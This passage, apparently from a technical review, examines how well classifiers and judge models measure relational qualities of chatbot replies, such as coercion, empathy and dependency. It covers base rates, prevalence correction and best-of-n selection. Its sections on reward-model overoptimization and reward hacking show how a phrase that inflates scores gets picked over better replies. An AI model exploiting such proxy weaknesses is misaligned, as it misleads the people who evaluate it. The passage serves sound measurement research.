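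He also looked at 46 comments that AMALIA had labelled as authority although no human annotator had. Claude Fable 5 read each comment twice, once with charitable instructions and once with sceptical ones, and a third pass settled disagreements. It attributed 36 of the 46 errors to surface cues: 14 to general moral outrage, ten to the mere presence of an authority figure, eight to remarks about equality, and four to nothing it could identify. The first two readings agreed on only 25 of the 46 comments. Among those 25, however, the share attributed to surface cues was higher, at 88%.

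The recovery gap is weaker evidence of shortcuts than Pita suggests. AMALIA answered yes to D, the easiest question, for only 17.9% of the comments in the main test, although the human labels mark half the comments in the collection as expressing authority. A model that answers the narrow questions this badly will have a large gap even if its overall judgments are sound, because the rule combines its wrong answers. The reading of the 46 errors is more direct evidence, but it comes from another language model and doesn't cover the comments that AMALIA labelled correctly. Pita notes that a small gap would show only that the model can apply the theory question by question, not that it does so when it answers the single prompt.

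### Comparing a reply with a neutral rewrite

Li and colleagues treat a document as the product of a construct C, such as coercion, and nuisance attributes Z, such as topic, style and length. An encoder that has learned only from unlabelled text mixes the two. They prove that one can rotate the axes of the model's internal space so that each axis blends C with Z, without changing how well the model fits the text. One therefore can't tell from the text alone which axis is the construct. Labels help, so the proof doesn't apply directly to a trained classifier, but they help only to the extent that C and Z vary independently in the labelled examples.

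One of their proposals is counterfactual neutralisation. A language model rewrites the text to remove the construct and keep everything else, and the researcher subtracts the score of the rewrite from the score of the original:

Ĉ = f(original) − f(neutral rewrite)

Suppose "I'd be lonely if you went, you know how much I love our evenings" scores 3.4 for coercion. A neutral rewrite that keeps the affection and the length might be "I hope you have a good time, you know how much I love our evenings". If the rewrite scores 3.1, most of the original score came from something other than pressure.

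The method depends heavily on the rewrite. If the language model also removes the affection, the subtraction counts the effect of affection as an effect of coercion. The rewrite also depends on the model's definition of pressure, and any pressure that definition omits stays in the baseline. Subtraction works cleanly only if the effects of the construct and the nuisance attributes on the score are additive, which they may not be. For example, a threat may affect the score more in a warm reply than in a cold one. Li and colleagues present the method as a proposal and say that such designs still need empirical study.

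They do try a simpler check, which measures how well nuisance attributes alone predict the score. Their example is a classifier for gratitude in Reddit comments. Length, punctuation and capital letters explained only 2.5% of the variation in its scores, but a summary of which words each comment used explained 77.6%. Adding the score to these attributes to predict the human labels raised the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen grateful comment ranks above an ungrateful one, from 0.966 to 0.983.

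Li and colleagues take the 77.6% as a sign that the score can largely be recovered from nuisance features. But people express gratitude by writing "thanks", so word choice is part of the construct as well as a possible shortcut. The classifier's mistakes, such as scoring a sarcastic "thank you" followed by an insult as grateful, are more informative than this figure. For coercion, a developer would have to separate words that express pressure, such as "or else", from words that only appear alongside it, such as "sister" or "dinner".

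Few researchers publish checks of this kind. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social constructs. Eleven gave full evidence of reliability. None fully showed that its score was distinct from nuisance attributes, though 11 offered partial evidence.

### When a matched pair shows no difference

A developer may write pairs of replies meant to differ only in the construct and find that the classifier gives both replies in a pair the same score. The replies may not differ as intended, or the classifier may be too coarse to detect the difference.

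In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) encountered this ambiguity in an empathy classifier. The classifier follows EPITOME, a scheme for scoring empathy in written support that Ashish Sharma, Adam Miner and colleagues (not the team behind the disempowerment scales) published in 2020. Two of EPITOME's scales matter here, both scored from 0 to 2. "Emotional reactions" covers warmth and concern, and "interpretations" covers whether the reply conveys an understanding of the person's experience.

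Jisun tested whether changing a language model's activations could make its replies more empathic. Adding a direction associated with understanding changed the wording of the replies considerably, but their understanding scores barely changed. Before concluding that the method had failed, Jisun checked whether the score could have detected an improvement.

The first check compared replies to two very different sets of prompts. Three language models replied to 40 emotional prompts and 40 neutral ones, mostly factual requests, and the classifier scored the replies. The table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores for the two sets, measured in standard deviations.

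| Model that wrote the replies | Warmth score | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 4.8 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1 | 0.00 |

The warmth scores for the two kinds of prompt barely overlapped, while the understanding scores overlapped heavily and, for Qwen, had the same average. Since the classifier receives both the prompt and the reply, it might have been responding to the emotional prompts rather than the replies. Jisun ruled this out for warmth by replacing every prompt with the same placeholder, which hardly changed the result.

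For the second, finer check, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair began and ended with the same warm sentences, but in the middle one named what that particular person was going through, while the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The warmth scores differed by only 0.09, so the replies seem to have been well matched for warmth. As expected, the more specific replies scored higher on understanding, by 0.12 overall (0.38 standard deviations, p = 0.16) and in 11 of the 16 pairs.

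The classifier's results on held-out data help explain this. On 617 labelled items, it never predicted the middle level of understanding. Only 23 items had that label, so missing them all lowered its accuracy by less than four points, and it still scored 82%. Learning to predict this level, which a slightly more understanding reply would reach, would have reduced the training loss only a little.

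Jisun also recruited six volunteers to compare a separate set of hand-written pairs. In the eight pairs that differed in warmth, the volunteers chose the warmer reply in 23 of 42 decisions. In eight others that differed in understanding, they chose the more understanding reply in 21 of 47. Both results are close to chance, so Jisun did not use the panel to decide whether the altered replies were more empathic.

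A researcher should therefore show that an instrument can detect a difference of the relevant size before treating a null result as evidence of no difference. This is why Jisun describes the effect on understanding as unmeasurable rather than zero. Likewise, Manir and Oates's identical supportiveness averages are evidence of steady supportiveness only if their classifier could have detected a fall.

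The rule also applies to Jisun's own check. With 16 pairs, a test has only about a 30% chance of detecting an effect of 0.38, and it would take nearly 60 pairs to raise that to 80%. So nobody has shown that the classifier can detect differences in understanding, but the check doesn't establish that it can't. The human panel also raises doubt about the pairs, because if people can't tell which of two such replies is more understanding, the replies may not differ as much as their author intended.

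A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't show what the score is responding to. When Jisun added a direction associated with warmth to Qwen, the warmth score rose by 0.29, about a quarter of the gap between replies to neutral and emotional prompts. Jisun notes that this may have added emotional wording without making the replies more empathic to a reader.

Another of Jisun's experiments shows how length can produce such an effect. Removing the understanding direction from Gemma shortened its replies from about 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o, the judge model, rated them 0.40 points lower for understanding on a seven-point scale. But GPT-4o also gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so the 34-word difference accounts for roughly 0.23 of the drop. After Jisun adjusted for both length and prompt, the remaining drop was 0.13, small enough to be due to chance.

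The EPITOME classifier's score also fell by 0.20, and adjusting for length hardly changed the drop. One reason is that the classifier cuts off its input after 64 tokens, so text past that point can't raise the score. The same cutoff would make a coercion classifier miss a threat in the last sentence of a long reply.

### Three qualities or one good impression

Even a classifier that passes these tests for each quality separately may give much the same score for all of them. Edward Thorndike described this in human raters in 1920 and called it the halo effect. Army officers' ratings of their men's intelligence, physique and character correlated more strongly than seemed plausible. A classifier could likewise learn only a general impression of how good a reply is, and its scores for coercion, dependency and autonomy support would then all measure that impression.

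Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix can reveal this. In the invented example below, human raters (H), a judge model (J) and a small classifier (S) each score the same replies for coercion (C), dependency (D) and lack of autonomy support (A). Autonomy support is reverse-scored so that higher scores are worse on all three qualities. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and those in bold are correlations between two methods scoring the same quality.

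| | H-C | H-D | H-A | J-C | J-D | J-A | S-C | S-D | S-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-C | (.70) | | | | | | | | |
| H-D | .22 | (.68) | | | | | | | |
| H-A | .26 | .21 | (.66) | | | | | | |
| J-C | **.62** | .25 | .28 | (.74) | | | | | |
| J-D | .25 | **.59** | .26 | .45 | (.72) | | | | |
| J-A | .28 | .25 | **.60** | .49 | .46 | (.71) | | | |
| S-C | **.43** | .23 | .25 | **.70** | .55 | .58 | (.82) | | |
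| S-D | .23 | **.40** | .24 | .56 | **.68** | .56 | .74 | (.81) | |
| S-A | .26 | .24 | **.41** | .57 | .56 | **.69** | .77 | .75 | (.80) |

The judge model does fairly well. Its coercion score correlates at .62 with human ratings of coercion, and at only .25 and .28 with human ratings of the other two qualities. The judge's own three scores correlate with each other at between .45 and .49, about twice as high as the correlations among the human ratings, so the judge has some halo. But these correlations are still lower than .62, so its scores depend more on the quality being rated than on the method.

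The classifier fails the same comparison. Its coercion score correlates at .74 with its own dependency score, but at only .43 with human ratings of coercion. If three scores all correlate with each other at about r, a single underlying dimension can explain (1 + 2r)/3 of their variation. This is about 84% for the classifier and 49% for the human raters, compared with 33% for unrelated scores.

A developer who compared the classifier only with the judge model might miss the problem. The classifier's coercion score correlates at .70 with the judge's coercion score, which looks like good convergent evidence. But it also correlates at .55 with the judge's dependency score, so much of the agreement comes from an impression that the two models share. They could easily share one if the judge had produced the classifier's training labels.

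In this example, the difference between the classifier's coercion and dependency scores correlates at .41 with the same difference in the human ratings, so the classifier still captures some information about which quality is present. A developer could look for that information by subtracting each reply's average score across the three qualities from its score on each one.

Some overlap between the qualities is also real, since a reply that threatens the user gives little support to their autonomy. The human ratings are a benchmark for how much overlap to expect, but only if the raters don't let their judgement of one quality affect their ratings of the others. It helps to have different people rate each quality and to include replies that are high in one quality but low in another, such as "See a therapist this week or I'll stop talking to you", which is coercive but pushes the user towards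 other help.

Real judge models can show a stronger collapse than the invented classifier. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer and colleagues, 2025) found correlations above 0.93 between the factors for most criteria in judges that grade general chatbot replies on several criteria. Those criteria concern overall quality, so the finding is only suggestive for coercion and dependency.

Jisun's data come closer because they measure two aspects of empathy with several instruments. GPT-4o and a second judge model agreed well on warmth (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.70 and 0.84) but less well on understanding (between −0.02 and 0.44). GPT-4o's understanding ratings also separated emotional from neutral prompts by at least 2.6 standard deviations for all three language models, while the second judge's ratings separated them clearly only for Gemma. GPT-4o may be better than the second judge at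 recognising understanding, or its understanding ratings may partly follow warmth. The correlation between GPT-4o's warmth and understanding ratings, among replies to emotional prompts only, would help distinguish these explanations.

The EPITOME classifier, at least, doesn't base its warmth and understanding scores on a single general impression of how good a reply is. When Jisun added the warmth direction to Llama, the classifier's warmth score rose by 0.11 and its understanding score fell by 0.22. A single impression would have moved both scores the same way.

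## Rare behaviours, error rates and counts

Even a classifier that has learned the right construct makes some mistakes. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases despite a good test score.

### Why precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of coercive replies (its recall) and leaves 98% of non-coercive replies unflagged (its specificity). A developer runs it on 100,000 replies from each of two products that differ in how often coercion occurs (the base rate).

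| | One reply in five is coercive | One reply in 1,000 is coercive |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive replies | 20,000 | 100 |
| Coercive replies flagged | 18,000 | 90 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 1,600 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 92% | 4% |
| Share of all replies flagged | 19.6% | 2.1% |

The classifier is equally accurate on both products. For the first, the flagged share is close to the true 20% because the false alarms nearly offset the missed cases. For the second, the flagged share is 21 times the true rate.

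Classifier errors can also hide a real change in coercion between versions of a product, or suggest a large change when there was none. If an update to the second product doubled the true rate of coercion, the flagged share would rise only from 2.09% to 2.18%. If the update instead made the wording brisker without changing the rate of coercion, and specificity fell to 97%, the flagged share would rise to 3.09%.

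### Detectors tested at one in five

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could detect their 14 reliance behaviours. They wrote a separate yes-or-no prompt for each behaviour and ran it on three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7. The models also received up to five messages before and after the one they were scoring. Every test set had one positive example to four negatives, so that they could compare common behaviours with rare ones. The team considered a detector satisfactory if its F1 was at least 0.70 and its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent") was at least 0.80.

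At least one detector met this standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The best F1 was 0.957 for exclusivity claims and 0.931 for emotional deference. But no detector found any examples of the two rarest behaviours, "no need to talk to others" and "compulsive return". Both are among the codes closest to the definition of overreliance.

The successes are probably somewhat overstated. For each behaviour, the team reports the best of 24 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning setting, chosen on the same data that produced the scores. "Feel less alone" has an F1 of 1 with GLM and 0 with Kimi, and the published figures are consistent with a test set containing only two positive examples.

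The test ratio is also far from the natural one. Only 9.8% of the 12,726 user messages had any of the 14 codes, and the most common code appeared in 4.8%. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their precision figures don't apply at rates this low.

The published recall and precision allow a rough estimate of what would happen, but the estimate depends on which messages caused the false alarms. Half of the negatives in the tests had some other reliance code, which made them harder to classify. Fewer than a tenth of the messages in the full collection have such a code. The second-to-last column below assumes that false alarms were equally common on both kinds of negative, and the last column assumes that they occurred only on the harder kind.

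| Behaviour | Share of user messages | Precision in the test | Estimated natural precision, errors equally common | Estimated natural precision, errors only on harder negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share private life | 4.8% | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Genuine companion | 3.6% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Emotional dependence | 1.4% | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Distress when the chatbot breaks its role | 0.33% | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
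| Distress after conflict | 0.19% | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The ranges are wide, and reporting false alarms separately for the two kinds of negative would narrow them. But for distress after conflict, most flags would be wrong under either assumption.

A detector with perfect precision in testing could still produce mostly false alarms across the full collection. The best detector for exclusivity claims raised no false alarms in testing, but with at most 16 positive examples, its five test sets contained at most 320 different negatives. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.9% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on 320 negatives. Across the full collection, that rate would produce nearly 120 false alarms alongside about 15 correct flags.

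### Screening 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues count even rarer behaviours. Their screening model, Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 7.35% of the 1.5 million conversations to Claude Opus 4.5 for grading. To check the screening, they ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated. Haiku discarded 12.07% of those in which Opus found anything moderate or severe.

This check uses the larger model as its reference, so it can't reveal cases that both models missed. It also used user-rated conversations, which differ from the main sample. Haiku let through 21.6% of them, about three times the share in ordinary traffic, so the share of relevant conversations it retains may also differ between the two.

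A low rate of false alarms by Opus would distort the counts more than losing a tenth of the cases. The 0.076% of conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs amounts to about 1,140, or 1% of those Opus graded. If Opus mistakenly gave a severe rating to one in 100 of the conversations it graded, false alarms alone could account for the whole figure.

The team validated the grading on 50 conversations, deliberately including many that an earlier classifier had rated severe. One person rated each conversation on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings.

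| Agreement with the human rating | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same level | 74.29% | 75.71% |
| Within one level | 96.29% | 90.29% |

Sharma and colleagues chose Opus because it made fewer large errors, with 13 ratings off by two or more levels compared with 34 for Sonnet. That is a sensible reason to prefer Opus, but a classifier that always answered "mild" would make such an error only when the correct rating was "severe". If severe vulnerability really occurs in about one conversation in 300, that classifier would be within one level on over 99% of ordinary conversations.

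Neither figure shows how often Opus gives a severe rating to a conversation that doesn't deserve one, and 50 conversations are too few to find out. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 non-severe conversations with no false alarms. The paper's confidence intervals don't account for these errors either. For example, the interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for beliefs that had actually become distorted reflects only the random sampling of conversations.

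Some evidence suggests that the severe ratings are not mostly false alarms. One summary of conversations in the severe group describes a chatbot confirming elaborate claims of surveillance and persecution over 30 to 50 exchanges, which is hard to mistake for ordinary use. However, Opus also wrote the descriptions behind these summaries. Having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations would be a stronger check, and a hundred would be enough to estimate precision to within about ten percentage points. But nobody read the raw conversations in the main sample, for privacy reasons.

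### Correcting a count with labelled examples

A developer who has human labels for some replies can use them to correct a count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

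For the product where one reply in 1,000 is coercive, this gives (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate. But the developer has to estimate specificity from labelled replies, and a small error changes the result substantially. An estimate of 98.1% instead of 98% would double the corrected rate to 0.21%, and an estimate of 97.9% would make it negative. Reducing the standard error of specificity to 0.1 percentage points would take about 20,000 labelled harmless replies. If one reply in ten were coercive, the same errors would only change the corrected rate to 10.1% or 9.9%.

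The formula still works if coercion becomes more or less common, as long as recall and specificity stay the same. But they can differ between chatbots, so estimates from one may not be valid for another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used judge models to grade two language models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, recall plus specificity minus 1 (the formula's denominator) was 0.09 when the judge Mistral Large graded one model's answers and 0.38 when it graded the other's. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse.

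The same could happen with coercion. Suppose two chatbots are both coercive in 5% of replies, but the classifier's specificity is 98% on the first and 96% on the second, whose style is more emotional. Correcting both results with the classifier's error rates on the first chatbot would give an estimate of 7.2% for the second.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating recall and specificity by subtracting the classifier's average excess over the human labels in a random sample from its rate on all replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this gives the right answer on average for samples of any size. Halterman and Keith, who recommend the method, give the 95% margin of error:

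margin = 1.96 × √(σ²_f / N + σ²_(f−Y) / n)

N is the number of replies the classifier scored, and n is the number that people labelled. The first variance is the variance of the classifier's labels, and the second is the variance of the difference between its labels and the human ones.

When a behaviour is rare, this margin can be wider than the one from human labels alone. For the product where one reply in 1,000 is coercive, 1,000 human labels would give a margin of about 0.9 percentage points around a true rate of 0.1%, compared with 0.2 points if the classifier were ignored. A refinement called PPI++ fixes this by giving the classifier less weight when it is less informative. If the number of unlabelled replies is very large, the classifier then reduces the variance by 79% when one reply in five is coercive, but by only 4% when one in 1,000 is.

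Developers can do better by choosing which replies to label. In design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed, each reply's chance of being labelled must be known and above zero, but the chances needn't be equal. The method replaces each label with a corrected value:

Ỹ = g + (R / π) × (Y − g)

Here g is the predicted human label, Y is the actual human label, R is 1 if someone labelled the reply and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that someone would label it.

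If people labelled 500 of the 2,088 flagged replies and 500 of the 97,912 unflagged ones, they would find about 22 coercive replies among the flagged ones. Each stands for about four, which suggests roughly 90 in total. They would probably find none among the unflagged replies, but a single one would add 196 to the estimate. Counting the coercive replies the classifier catches therefore takes little labelling, but the number it misses remains uncertain. If nobody labels any unflagged replies, the method can't correct for missed cases. A screening step like Haiku's creates the same gap unless people also label some of the discarded conversations.

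Egami and colleagues designed the method mainly for studying relationships, such as whether certain users receive more coercive replies. In one of their simulations, the classifier was 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals that ignored its errors contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that using a language model's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels can make such corrected estimates more precise.

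All these methods treat the human labels as correct, so they inherit gaps in the rubric and errors in the labels. Labelling errors distort the results especially when the behaviour is rare. If annotators wrongly mark one harmless reply in 200 as coercive, a true rate of 0.1% becomes 0.6% in the labels, and the correction moves the estimate towards 0.6%.

The margins above also assume that replies are independent, which they rarely are. Five of the 114 transcripts in *From Reliance to Overreliance* contain 61% of the messages with any reliance code. A developer should therefore sample from many users and calculate the margin by user rather than by message.

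### Small models against large ones

Cost matters most when a product scores every reply. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates that a million requests cost roughly $5 to $33 with fine-tuned encoders and $190 to $2,700 with prompted large models. A system like Manir and Oates's, which scores five candidate replies to each message, would cost five times as much. The paper covers general tasks, such as sorting encyclopedia entries into categories. Prompting with examples didn't beat the best encoder on that task, but on another the prompted models reached 96% accuracy, compared with 93% to 95% for the encoders.

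Relational labels can be much harder for the simplest models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested ways to detect replies in which a sales assistant exploits a customer's vulnerability, such as distress or money trouble. A classifier based only on word frequencies ranked a manipulative reply above an acceptable one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the customer's message made the classifier slightly worse.

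Fine-tuning helps small models considerably. In *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters identified manipulation in dialogues with 82.6% accuracy, more than an earlier fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters.

*ConVAWG* (2026) reports a wider gap. Models read synthetic conversations involving abuse of women and girls and predicted how severe the next conversation would be on a scale from 0 to 4. Longformer, a fine-tuned encoder that accepts long texts, was right 66.9% of the time, compared with 18.3% for a prompted GPT-5.2 and 18.7% for DeepSeek-V4.

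Longformer's advantage doesn't show that it is better at recognising abuse. The two prompted models answered "4" for about 80% of the examples, so they may have recognised the abuse but misapplied the scale. A model learns from fine-tuning how often each level occurs, and a few examples in the prompt might have corrected much of the prompted models' error. Longformer also did slightly worse than a rule that predicts no change in severity.

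Encoders can also lose their advantage when the material changes. *Empath* (2026) compared how well models identified emotions in crisis-counselling dialogues, and Mistral-7B, a prompted model with seven billion parameters, was the most accurate. One encoder was trained on single sentences and another on individual Reddit posts, so neither had learned to use the earlier turns of a conversation.

Among prompted models, size does not reliably predict performance. Gemma 4, the smallest of the three in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, often did best. With the best prompt for each behaviour and no reasoning step, its average F1 was 0.827, compared with 0.782 for GLM and 0.768 for Kimi. Each model's average excludes the behaviours that model never detected.

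A small fine-tuned model is therefore a good choice when a developer has many labels from the same kind of conversation. Such labels are hardest to get for rare behaviours. *From Reliance to Overreliance*, for example, contains only one instance of compulsive return, which is not enough to fine-tune a detector.

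## What happens when the score chooses the response

A developer who only counts coercive replies can correct the total for the classifier's errors. This is harder when a system uses the scores to choose replies, because the classifier is more likely to have overrated the reply with the best score than the others.

### How much selection changes the replies

Best-of-n selection, as in Manir and Oates's system, sends the highest-scoring of n candidate replies to the same message. (In this section a higher score is always better, so coercion counts in reverse.) Researchers measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the replies that users would get with and without it:

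d = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the chatbot sends reply y without selection, and p(y) is the probability with it. If selection makes no difference, d is zero. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses this divergence for best-of-n selection and gives an upper limit:

d ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the limit is 0.19 for two candidates, 0.81 for five and 2.50 for 32. The value of d is close to the limit if the chatbot almost never repeats a reply and scores almost never tie. If the chatbot writes the same reply five times, selection has no effect and d is zero.

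### When selection keeps helping

Suppose the score S and the construct C are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation r is 0.5. Then C = rS + e, where e is independent of S and averages zero. Choosing replies by S can't favour those with a high e, so on average the construct gains r times as much as the score.

The highest-scoring of five replies is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations better than a random reply on the score and 0.58 better on the construct. With 32 candidates, the gains are 2.07 and 1.03. Each extra candidate adds less to the average gain, but never reduces it. A developer who reports the gain in the score overstates the gain in the construct by a factor of two.

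How well a score chooses a response depends on its correlation with the construct among candidate replies to the same message. A validation study that pools replies from many conversations can find a much higher correlation. Suppose three-quarters of the variation in both the score and the construct lies between conversations, where they correlate at 0.8, and the rest lies between replies to the same message, where they correlate at 0.2. The pooled correlation is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. But the standard deviation among replies to one message is half that of replies in general, so choosing the highest-scoring of five gains only 1.16 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.12 standard deviations.

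### How extra candidates can make replies worse

Suppose that 5% of candidate replies contain a phrase such as "it's entirely up to you", which greatly raises the score without making the reply more supportive of autonomy. The chance that at least one candidate contains the phrase is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, with five candidates and 81% with 32. If a reply with the phrase always outscores one without it, the system will choose a reply with the phrase whenever there is one, even if another candidate supports autonomy better.

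The table shows the average gain in the construct, in standard deviations, compared with sending a random candidate. Apart from the phrase, the score and construct still correlate at 0.5. In the last column, replies with the phrase are one standard deviation worse on average, which could happen if the chatbot mostly uses the phrase to soften pressure.

| Candidates | No phrase | Phrase unrelated to quality | Phrase more common in bad replies |
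|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 32 | 1.03 | 0.37 | −0.38 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.55 | −0.40 |

When the phrase is unrelated to quality, choosing from 32 candidates gives a smaller gain than choosing from five. The gain recovers with 100 candidates because several of them contain the phrase, and the system picks the highest-scoring of those. When the phrase is more common in bad replies, choosing from five candidates still helps, but choosing from 32 is worse than not choosing at all. The score rises with every extra candidate in all three columns, so a developer who watched only the score would think the replies were steadily improving.

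### Which errors do the damage

An error does no harm if it is the same for every candidate. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to all the scores leaves their order unchanged. The damage depends on how the errors vary between candidates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this damage in reward models, which score replies by how much people would prefer them. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for human judgment. They trained smaller models on its preferences, selected replies by the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the larger model. The larger model's score first rose and then fell, following a simple curve:

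gain = α√d − βd

This formula, chosen using results for up to 1,000 candidates, correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger models and more training data gave better results, and models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, since the gain would then never reverse. Heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, could explain it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a system that accepts only replies scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold far enough brings average quality back to where it started, because a very high score then nearly always comes from a huge error rather than an excellent reply.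 If the errors are independent and have light enough tails, quality keeps rising.

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. A classifier that scores from 1 to 5 can't make unlimited errors, so heavy tails are probably not the main danger for relational scores. But the phrase in the table does damage even when errors are limited, because it only requires errors that depend on what a reply contains. Kwa and colleagues note that errors in practice don't seem to be independent of quality.

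Selecting responses more strongly by an imperfect score can make their quality rise and then fall, but other patterns are possible. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which selecting too strongly must lower quality. According to Wahi, the paper's analysis also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

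More training data lets a developer select harder, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled. They then selected from up to 8,192 replies. The best gain from each model grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. For the smallest model, log M fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

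A companion app that picks the highest-scoring of five responses applies much less selection pressure than these experiments did. That is reassuring only if misleading cues are rare, because if half of the candidates contain a misleading phrase, at least one of five will contain it 97% of the time.

### Predicting the gain from repeated ratings

A developer would like to know before deploying a classifier how much selection will improve replies. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method called PACE that estimates this from a sample of texts, each rated by at least two people:

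predicted gain = A√d + Bd

This has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted, but PACE estimates the coefficients before any selection. A is √2 times the correlation between the scores and the human ratings, multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratings. In the normal example above, A is √2 × 0.5, or 0.71, and B is zero.

B describes how the gain bends as selection gets stronger. With z as the standardised score and J as the human rating minus its average:

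B = E[J z²] − ⅔ × E[J z] × E[z³]

The first term is positive if texts with unusually high or low scores tend to have above-average ratings. The second term corrects for skew in the scores. If a few replies score very high because of a phrase but are otherwise ordinary, B will usually be negative, so a prediction from A alone would be too optimistic.

Choi and colleagues tested PACE on news summaries, translations and stories. They used 30% of the texts to estimate A and B, then predicted how much average human ratings would rise if they gave more weight to high-scoring texts among the other 70%. They repeated this with 50 random splits. The table shows the average errors at d = 0.10, in units that differ between rows.

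| Texts and source of the score | Actual gain | Error using A and B | Error using A alone | Error ignoring the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, one human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, one human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, one human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The last column comes from a formula that uses how much the scores and ratings vary but not whether they agree. For GPT-4o's scores, the formula's error is more than twice the gain. A developer therefore can't infer from consistent human ratings how much selecting responses by a given score will help.

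PACE covers only very weak selection. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to d = 0.10, while picking the better of two replies gives a d of about 0.19. A system could stay near d = 0.10 by picking the better of two replies three-quarters of the time and a random one otherwise. In the normal example, selection of that strength would improve the construct by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

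The main tests also reweighted whole collections of texts instead of choosing between alternatives for the same input. Their gains may therefore partly reflect differences between inputs, which a system choosing a reply can't exploit. When Choi and colleagues trained a chatbot by DPO, it achieved only about half the gain that ideal selection of the same strength would have produced. A second reward model, rather than people, measured this gain. PACE's average error in that experiment was 0.017, not much better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain.

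Even so, PACE needs only data that a developer of a coercion classifier could collect. Rating 300 replies twice instead of once takes 300 extra judgments, and developers can reuse the ratings for any classifier that scores the same replies. But the ratings have to be reasonably consistent. On the summaries, adding random noise to them removed the advantage of including B.

### A preference model choosing among 32 replies

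A developer may also affect relational qualities by selecting replies for something else. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, favours disempowering ones. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering replies, and the team kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model instructed to be disempowering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of the 360, and Opus graded them.

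For comparison, the team used two artificial preference models that followed the grader's labels, one always avoiding disempowering replies and the other always choosing them. These showed how far selection could change the result. Selecting with the standard model changed the rate of disempowering replies little, even with 32 replies to choose from.

Sharma and colleagues had reason to fear a rise, because Claude.ai users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The result suggests that the standard model doesn't simply reproduce that preference. But the model offers little protection against disempowering replies, so a developer who wants fewer of them needs a score that targets them directly.

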